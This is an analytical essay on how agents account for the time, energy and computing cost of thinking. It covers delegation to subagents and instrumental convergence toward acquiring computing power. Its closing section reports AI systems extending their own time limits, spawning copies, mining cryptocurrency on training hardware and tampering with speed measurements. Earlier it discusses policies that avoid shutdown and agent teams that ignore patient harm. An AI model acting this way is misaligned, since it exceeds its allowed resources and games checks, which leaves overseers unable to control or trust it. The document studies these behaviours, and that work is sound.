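Phones and laptops slow their processors when they get too hot, so the same program may run more slowly in a parked car than in a cool office, and more slowly after ten minutes of hard calculation than at the start. In Russell and Subramanian's model, the machine always runs at the same speed.

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) work out a related effect for a computer in space, which can cool itself only by radiating heat. If its surroundings are much colder than it is, using 16 times as much power doubles its temperature, which doubles the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A computer running at this minimum, known as Landauer's bound, would then erase eight times as many bits per second, but only half as many in total before a fixed supply of energy ran out.

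When power is limited, energy use also causes delay. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* calculates a data centre's output as its available power divided by the energy per token. With one megawatt for its processors and 4 joules per token, a data centre can produce 250,000 tokens a second across all its users. At full capacity, one agent can think for longer only if others wait.

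### What others learn from thinking time

The taxi driver who saw the traveller studying her map guessed that she didn't know the city. Frydman and Krajbich (2022), in *Using Response Times to Infer Others’ Private Information*, tested whether people draw such conclusions from thinking time alone. They had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of eight. In each round the computer picked A or B at random, and the students guessed in turn which it was, earning a dollar if they were right. Each student could see all earlier guesses and had a private clue that was correct two thirds of the time.

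In this game it can be rational for a player to ignore her own clue. If the first two players guess A, a third player whose clue points to B should infer that two clues favour A and only one favours B. She should therefore guess A, and so should everyone after her. From then on, the guesses reveal nothing about the players' clues, and if the first two clues were wrong, the whole group may guess wrong.

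Students' thinking times gave information about their clues that their guesses alone did not. Students who went along with the majority took a median of 1.8 seconds when their clue agreed with it and 3.7 seconds when it didn't. In half of the rounds, later players could see how long each earlier player had taken. In those rounds, when their own clue contradicted the previous guess, they followed the clue 65.5 per cent of the time after a slow guess and 33.1 per cent after a fast one. When they couldn't see the times, they followed it 42.7 per cent of the time after a slow guess and 38.0 per cent after a fast one.

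Seeing the times didn't significantly raise earnings overall, because few rounds start with two wrong clues. In those rounds, average earnings rose from 11 to 30 cents among later players whose clue contradicted the previous guess. Every turn lasted ten seconds however quickly the student answered, so hesitating delayed nobody. A model that includes thinking only as a delay would therefore leave out its effect on the other players.

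An agent may also think faster to hide something. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, studied bargaining in which a buyer could reject a first price and wait for a second. Buyers took longer to reject a price when the goods were worth more to them, because they were giving up a better deal. Sellers who saw a slow rejection lowered the price by less. Buyers rejected faster when they knew the seller could see their timing, but their times still revealed something about what they would pay.

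Deciding faster causes more mistakes, so a buyer has to weigh the value of further thought against what the delay reveals to the seller. In an experiment, sellers reacted clearly to the buyer's decision time when the screen displayed it, or when they had first played without being able to see it. They showed little sign of using it when they could watch the buyer's decisions from the start and nothing drew attention to the timing. In a separate survey, nearly half of respondents said they pay attention to timing when they bargain.

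### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's bound is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit could take less energy as the universe cools. Sandberg and colleagues suggest this could explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations. Advanced ones may be aestivating, or sleeping through a period that is too warm, to save their energy for later. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin. In roughly 1.4 trillion years it will fall below a permanent minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by the expansion of the universe. At that temperature, a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

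A civilisation with reversible computers would still have a reason to wait, because the computers would have to erase bits to correct occasional errors. The minimum temperature matters because without it a civilisation could always gain by waiting longer and would never start. Sandberg and colleagues think that about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the radiation will reach in some 270 billion years, is a more realistic working temperature than the minimum. Waiting until then would still multiply the number of erasures by about 300 million.

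Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument assumes a computer can get rid of entropy, the physical measure of disorder, only by sending it into the background radiation. A computer can also transfer entropy to any matter that is below its maximum entropy. Each bit erased uses up one bit of that matter's remaining capacity, whatever the temperature of space.

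Suppose a computer has a gram of water at 360 kelvin and another at 280. An ideal engine can run on the heat flowing between them and use the work to erase bits, passing the entropy into the cooler water. When both reach 320 kelvin, their combined entropy has risen by about 0.066 joules per kelvin, enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so the computer gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

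Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned that erasing bits could use up the order in some other system instead of energy, but they presumed that making such a system would take work unless a civilisation found one ready-made. Bennett and colleagues point out that the universe is still full of matter at different temperatures. They conclude that waiting helps only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to the same temperature. Until then, a civilisation that has used up the temperature differences in its own matter can create new ones by building an insulated box from other matter and enclosing some of the colder background radiation in it. An engine that runs on the heat flowing from the civilisation's matter into the box can then erase bits. Once no matter is left for more boxes, the number of further erasures depends on the difference between the civilisation's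 temperature and that of space, so the civilisation should wait for space to become as cold as possible.

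## Handing deliberation to tools, other computers and subagents

A calculation takes time and gives off heat wherever it runs, but whether a Cartesian formalism counts them depends on which side of the agent's boundary the calculation is on. Suppose an agent needs the factors of a large number, and finding them would take its processor an hour. In Hutter's model that hour doesn't count, because the calculation happens on the agent's private tape. If the agent instead rents an identical processor, it pays a fee, sends the number as an action and receives the answer as a percept, which takes at least one cycle. The best agent in this model would never rent the processor, because another policy produces the same later actions without asking for the factors.

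A rented processor may differ from the agent's own in speed, control and trustworthiness, but only in degree. A network adds delay, but a local processor also waits for its memory. An agent may even have less control over its own thinking, since people often can't stop worrying about a problem, while a customer can usually cancel a rented calculation. The rental company could return a wrong answer or find out what the agent is working on, but the agent's own hardware can also make errors, and the agent's hesitation can reveal its plans. If the environment runs the agent too, as in Orseau and Ring's final model, both calculations take time and can go wrong, so moving the boundary between agent and environment changes only which delays and errors a theorist counts as the agent's.

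### Turning pieces in Tetris

People often use their surroundings to do part of their thinking. Kirsh and Maglio studied this in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994) using Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling pieces to fill rows. They call an action pragmatic if it mainly brings the agent closer to a physical goal, and epistemic if it mainly makes thinking easier, faster or more reliable.

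Kirsh and Maglio wrote a program that plays Tetris as a standard theory of skill would predict. It identifies the piece, chooses a place for it, works out the necessary moves and only then makes them. Pieces arrive in a random orientation, so one with four distinct orientations is equally likely to need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns, an average of 1.5. Human players turned pieces more often than that. They occasionally started turning a piece within a tenth of a second, before all of it was on the screen.

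Some of these early turns help identify the piece, because turning it as it emerges can show its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting. Players did this more often when neither the visible part nor its column was enough to identify the piece. None of them reported noticing that different pieces start in different columns, so they seem to have learned when a turn was informative without consciously working it out.

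Other turns spare the player from rotating the piece mentally. Choosing the key takes about 200 milliseconds, and turning the piece 90 degrees on the screen can take as little as 100 more. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. Using the key therefore saves at least half a second, during which a piece falls five squares at the game's top speed. The mental estimate comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether two shapes matched. Their response times also included recognising the shapes and pressing a button, so the estimate probably overstates how long the mental turn takes.

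Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for this use of physical action to reduce mental work. It doesn't always help. In some experiments, turning an object by hand made it harder to imagine the object turning. Researchers disagree about whether Tetris players make more or fewer epistemic moves as they improve. Skilled players may be better at finding useful turns, but a player who recognises a piece at once gains little from turning it.

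Epistemic actions are a problem for planners that represent only the physical world. A player who moves a piece left and then back leaves it in the same column, so such a planner would count both moves as wasted. Kirsh and Maglio conclude that the states a planner searches through must also include the agent's information.

### When to delegate

An agent can decide whether to hand over a calculation by extending the value of computation to cover the costs of using a helper:

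value of delegating = G − W − M − C − p · L

Here G is how much better a correct answer from the helper would be than whatever the agent would do alone. W, M and C are what the agent loses by waiting, by communicating (including any fee) and by checking the answer. The probability that the agent acts on a wrong answer is p, and L is how much worse that would be than acting on a correct one. In Tetris, C and p are close to zero because the game shows the turned piece at once and always correctly.

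Suppose an accountant can estimate a client's tax bill herself or ask a specialist, whose answer, if correct, is worth 500 euros more than her estimate. Waiting costs 100 euros, and explaining the case and paying the fee cost 60. The specialist is wrong one time in ten, and acting on a wrong answer costs 2,000 compared with acting on a correct one. Without a check, delegating is worth 500 − 100 − 60 − 200 = 140 euros. If a check costing 80 lets her find and correct three quarters of the errors, the expected loss from errors falls from 200 to 50, and delegating is worth 500 − 100 − 60 − 80 − 50 = 210. If the check cost 160, delegating with it would be worth only 130, so she would do better to skip it.

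The work needed to check an answer depends heavily on the question. Anyone can check two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if finding them took months. But if a helper reports that a delivery route is the shortest possible, checking the claim may take as much work as finding the route.

### Total work and elapsed time

Helpers that work at the same time can shorten the wait while increasing the total work. Suppose a job would take one agent 100 minutes. The agent must do 10 minutes of the work itself, but helpers can divide the other 90 equally. Each helper needs 3 minutes to read its instructions, and the agent then needs half a minute per helper to combine the results.

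| Helpers | Elapsed time (minutes) | Total work (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 33.5 | 117.5 |
| 10 | 27 | 135 |
| 20 | 27.5 | 170 |

With ten helpers the agent waits 73 minutes less, but the total work rises by 35 minutes. If a minute of work costs one euro, the team is better than the single agent when each minute of delay costs more than about 48 cents. In a model that counts only the price of the work and ignores delay, the single agent is always better. With 20 helpers, combining the results takes so long that the job finishes later than with ten.

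*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares growing teams of AI agents to growing firms and suggests judging an extra agent by its marginal effect. In the example, the tenth helper shortens the wait by half a minute and adds 3.5 minutes of work. That helper is worth adding only if a minute of delay costs more than 7 euros, even though the team as a whole is worthwhile at a much lower cost of delay.

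Customers of AI companies can also pay for speed without changing the amount of work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price. A job of 100,000 output tokens then costs 8 dollars instead of 4. If the job would normally take 50 minutes, fast mode can save up to 30, and saving the full 30 is worth the extra 4 dollars if each minute of waiting costs more than about 13 cents. A fixed penalty per token can't represent this choice, because both modes use the same number of tokens.

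### Letting a computer run the calculation

A language model can work through a calculation in words or write a program and have a computer run it. According to *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), writing out every step of a calculation with N steps takes a number of tokens proportional to N, while a program may take only a few dozen however large N is. The paper also proves that a model with access to code can produce solutions that a model limited to text can't. Experiments reviewed in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) found that running code makes models more reliable at mathematical and algorithmic problems.

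But counting tokens leaves out the work the computer does. The model may need only 30 tokens to start a trillion-step loop that takes nearly 17 minutes to run at a billion steps a second.

### One agent or a team

A language model can also delegate to other language models, often called subagents. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of its research tool, in which a lead agent sends subagents to search for different parts of an answer. On Anthropic's own tests, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone. In one task, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed. Using subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex questions.

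Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* reports that the improvement in performance was strongly linked to token use, so some of it may have come from doing more work rather than from dividing it among agents. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question.

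Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving each team the same total limit on reasoning steps as a single agent. They tested nine models, four team designs and six sets of tasks. On average, the teams scored 0.3 per cent lower than single agents, but results ranged from 81 per cent higher to 70 per cent lower.

Teams of agents did best on financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately. They did worst on planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone in place and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

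Kim and colleagues estimate that a team needs 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. They also found that adding agents tended to lower scores on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. That threshold may not hold today, because the models they tested are much weaker than current ones and their teams were small. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which reports more recent tests on building web applications, found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, although total use kept rising as teams grew.

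Much larger teams can succeed if the work divides well and checking takes little computation. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens. But the second team used a newer model and started with 47 results from the first proof, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra agents helped.

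The agents' computations could also interfere with one another physically. When 100 agents shared one machine, it ran out of memory, disk space or processor capacity so often that the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs. For the larger team, they gave each agent its own virtual machine and set up a shared database where agents could claim tasks. A model that assigns each helper a fixed computational cost and delay would leave out this interference.

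### Who checks the whole?

Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). But each part of a job can meet its instructions while the combined result is harmful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams catch such problems as often as a single agent does. In each team, a manager agent divided a programming task among eight coding agents running on the same model.

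One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was required to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to 1,000 dollars or less. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even treating only 27 of them at 4,000 dollars each and discharging everyone else at 500 dollars each would cost an average of 1,445 dollars per patient.

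With Claude Mythos Preview, programs written by teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. A program that misses more cases also costs less, so the teams weren't simply worse programmers. The researchers used the single agent's balance between safety and cost as their standard.

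They then had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. In a statistical analysis across the models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' did, but the gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these differences in behaviour. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others.

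Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. An agent that delegates to a team should therefore count a check of the combined result as part of C, and shouldn't assume that more helpers will make p smaller.

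The evidence was weaker on a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 percentage points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Srinivasan and colleagues again found signs of diffusion of responsibility in teams, but Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing, noticing and fixing problems consistently explained part of the gap.

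## Why an agent that models its own thinking values computing power

Besides renting processors or starting subagents, an agent can try to obtain more computing power of its own. Some writers on AI safety argue that agents with almost any goal have a reason to do so. Their argument runs as follows:

1. For most goals, faster or longer computation leads to better choices.
2. The agent's model of the world includes this fact.
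3. The agent can acquire computing power.
4. The agent therefore has a reason to acquire it.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to model their own operation, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless something counteracted these tendencies. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, gives the example of a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, so it has a reason to get more, even by breaking into other people's computers.

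Some things help an agent achieve almost any final goal, meaning anything it wants for its own sake, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom (2012) calls this instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. His list of such things includes better reasoning, more efficient algorithms and extra resources, such as computing power, which a superintelligent system could use to run faster and for longer.

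### What a faster machine is worth

The value of a faster machine is the rise in the value of the best program it can run:

value of upgrade = max V(l, M′, **E**) − max V(l, M, **E**)

Here M is the old machine, M′ is the new one, and each maximum is over the programs l that the machine can run. Russell and Subramanian's three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the best program on the old machine is worth 0.25.

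On a machine twice as fast, r₃ finishes in 3.5 seconds. The deadline comes later than that with probability 0.65, so running r₃ alone is worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, and no other program is worth more. Doubling the speed is therefore worth 0.205.

| Speed | Value of the best program | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.578 | 0.123 |
| 8 | 0.639 | 0.061 |

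Having more time can help an agent as much as having a faster machine. If the deadline could fall at any moment in the first 20 seconds instead of the first 10, the best program on the original machine would also be worth 0.455. This holds only if the problem stays the same while the agent thinks. The traveller in the taxi would gain from a quicker way to compare routes, but if she spent ten more minutes with the map, her answer might be out of date.

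Faster hardware may be worth less to an agent that can't change its program. If the agent always runs r₂, doubling the speed raises its value from 0.25 to 0.375, a gain of 0.125. To gain the full 0.205, it has to switch to a program that was too slow on the old hardware.

If the agent models its thinking as using no time or other resources, it expects an answer of quality 0.7 from either machine. It therefore gives the upgrade no value, even though the faster machine would help. Without the second premise, the agent lacks this reason to want a better processor.

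### Models in which the agent already knows the best plan

The mathematical versions of the argument mostly concern other resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, and the agent uses resources to act in each one. They prove that an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will still take resources from it if taking them yields at least as many resources as it uses, and if they make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without outside resources.

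In the simplest example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. If the regions it cares about start with enough 0s, every optimal plan destroys all, or all but one, of the bits in the region it doesn't care about.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent needs energy to carry out its plan but no computing power to find it, because the model gives it the best feasible plan. They acknowledge this limit and suggest that only agents with bounded rationality may have an incentive to acquire computing power. They could represent a slow computer by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it obtains certain resources, but they consider this ad hoc. It would not explain what the agent does during the other 99 turns. They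 would prefer to model the agent as part of its environment, and name Orseau and Ring's framework as a starting point.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as roughly the average reward it can obtain across many possible goals if it follows the best policy for each. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose to stay in either of two states can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where somebody can shut the agent down, the best policy for most goals keeps such options open.

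This definition of power gives the agent 2/3 whether or not it has time to work out which state is better. Suppose that comparing the two states lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. It can then expect only about 0.47 if it compares them, so it should pick one at random and expect 0.5, and the second option adds nothing. If a faster processor shrinks the loss to 0.05, the agent can expect about 0.62 by comparing them. The processor makes the second option useful, but the agent's power under this definition stays at 2/3.

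Turner and colleagues also recall an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. An agent asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture, turns the whole planet into computers. If thinking took no time or computing power, the agent would already have the proof and would not need to convert the planet. Bostrom's agent that wants to calculate the decimals of pi differs because calculating is its final goal. It would value computers as a car maker values factories, even if it needed no time to decide what to do.

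### When more computing power is not worth having

An agent with a definite deadline may reach a point where extra speed is useless. If the deadline in the three-procedure example is always at 6 seconds, doubling the speed is worth 0.2, because the agent can use r₃ instead of r₂, but doubling it again is worth nothing. A 10 per cent increase in the original speed is also worth nothing, because r₃ would still take 6.4 seconds and miss the deadline.

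Even when more speed would help an agent, another use of its resources may help more. Omohundro expects a rational system to divide its resources so that a little more would be equally useful in each part. If spending another 100 euros on processors would win the chess robot one more game a year, and spending it on chess books would win three, the robot should buy the books. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro points out that a more efficient algorithm improves an agent's performance from then on. This can reduce the need for hardware, but it can also make each new processor more useful.

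Bostrom accepts that intelligence isn't always worth the resources it requires. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own knowledge. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

But Bostrom also argues that an agent may keep acquiring computing power even when the returns fall steeply. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can use extra resources to keep checking that it has made 32. Suppose success is worth 1, there is a 1 per cent chance of an undetected fault, and each check finds and corrects nine tenths of the remaining faults. The first check is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If each check costs 0.0005, the agent should stop after two. If checks cost nothing and the agent has nothing else to do, it should never stop. The cost of acquiring and using computing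 power therefore matters as much as how quickly the benefits shrink.

Acquiring computing power takes time. Suppose the agent with the uncertain deadline must stop work for d seconds to install the processor that is twice as fast. Running r₃ afterwards is worth 0.455 − 0.07d, which is less than the original 0.25 if installation takes longer than about 2.9 seconds. Acquisition also uses energy that the agent could have used for thinking. An agent that cares about the total amount of computation rather than its speed may do best to wait, as in the aestivation hypothesis.

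Some goals leave an agent no time to improve its reasoning. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Improving its reasoning first would delay the delivery. But if the agent had to deliver milk every day, an improvement that took five minutes and saved two minutes per trip would have saved more time than it took by the third day.

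### From a reason to a prediction

Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help with many of a person's goals, but trying to become one takes years and will probably fail. The four-step argument likewise shows only that the agent has a reason to acquire computing power. Whether it should do so depends on the time and resources required, the risks and its other options.

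*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one of them. A chess robot that also cares about the law may want a faster processor without being willing to steal one. Gallow argues that anyone who assumes a superintelligent agent could acquire computing power with few drawbacks is already assuming something about its desires, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. That is true of a dislike of stealing, but acquiring computing power also takes time or energy that the agent could have used for its own goal, and greater skill can reduce the amount needed whatever the goal is.

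Gallow also considers Sia, an ideally rational agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. When a choice leads to further choices, she tends to prefer the action that leaves her more choices later. Gallow finds no similar tendency for Sia to improve her own reasoning, and suggests that she might avoid improving it because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards.

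This doesn't settle what an agent with limited computing power would do. Sia can already work out which plan is best, so she lacks the main reason for wanting a better processor. Gallow's point about unpredictability applies to limited agents, but an agent can often predict a result without predicting the steps. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, someone playing a much stronger chess program can't foresee its moves but can be confident that it will win. A weak chess program could similarly predict that it would win more games with a faster processor, without predicting which moves it would play.

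Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closer to treating computing power directly. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. Any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to all outcomes will prefer one position to another if the first covers the second's whole range and extends a little beyond it in every direction. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can extend an agent's range in this way, but admits that this is quite an idealisation.

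An agent usually has to give something up to get more computing power. If it spends its money on a processor, it can't spend that money on fuel, so neither purchase lets it do everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to a half, leaving the other three at one sixth each.

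| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, and the hard-to-please one prefers the second. If a processor helped mainly to avoid disasters and a factory helped mainly to achieve one ambitious result, an observer would need to know something about the agent's goals to predict which it would buy. Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of almost absolute power, because they would have to give up much less.

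### Systems that exceeded their computing limits

A few AI systems have extended their own time limits or used computing resources in ways nobody had authorised. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built a system that uses language models to design, program and write up machine-learning experiments. Lu, Lu and colleagues reported in *The AI Scientist* (2024) that when experiments ran over their time limit, the system sometimes tried to lengthen the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it kept starting new copies of its own program until the researchers intervened.

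*Let It Flow*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Alibaba, describes a more serious case. During training, one of their agents mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for that training. Neither its instructions nor its tasks called for this.

Such systems may value computing power, or they may just remove whatever keeps them from finishing a task. Extra time would have had value for Sakana's system, by the same calculation as for a later deadline. But a system that habitually works around errors would also have tried to extend the limit, since a time limit stops a program much as any other error does. The limit also applied to the experiments, not to the system's deliberation about them. Repeatedly starting copies of itself brought the system no apparent benefit and looks more like a programming mistake than an attempt to gain computing power.

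The evaluation organisation METR reported a case in 2025 that fits the second explanation better. When METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster, the model interfered with the measurement of its speed. This could improve its score without any more computing power. The Alibaba agent did take computing power, but mining turns that power into money and doesn't improve the agent's decisions.

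Training could also produce a habit of taking computing power in a system that has no model of why computing power helps. If the system happens to use extra processor time and scores better as a result, training may reinforce the behaviour.

An experiment could separate these explanations by offering an agent extra computing power at a price before it reaches any limit. An agent that values computing power for improving its decisions should buy more when the improvement would be larger, and none when there would be no improvement. An agent that only removes obstacles should ignore the offer until a limit stops it. Operators might be able to keep the obstacle-removing agent within its limits by making them more generous, but an agent that wants better decisions could still have a reason to exceed them.
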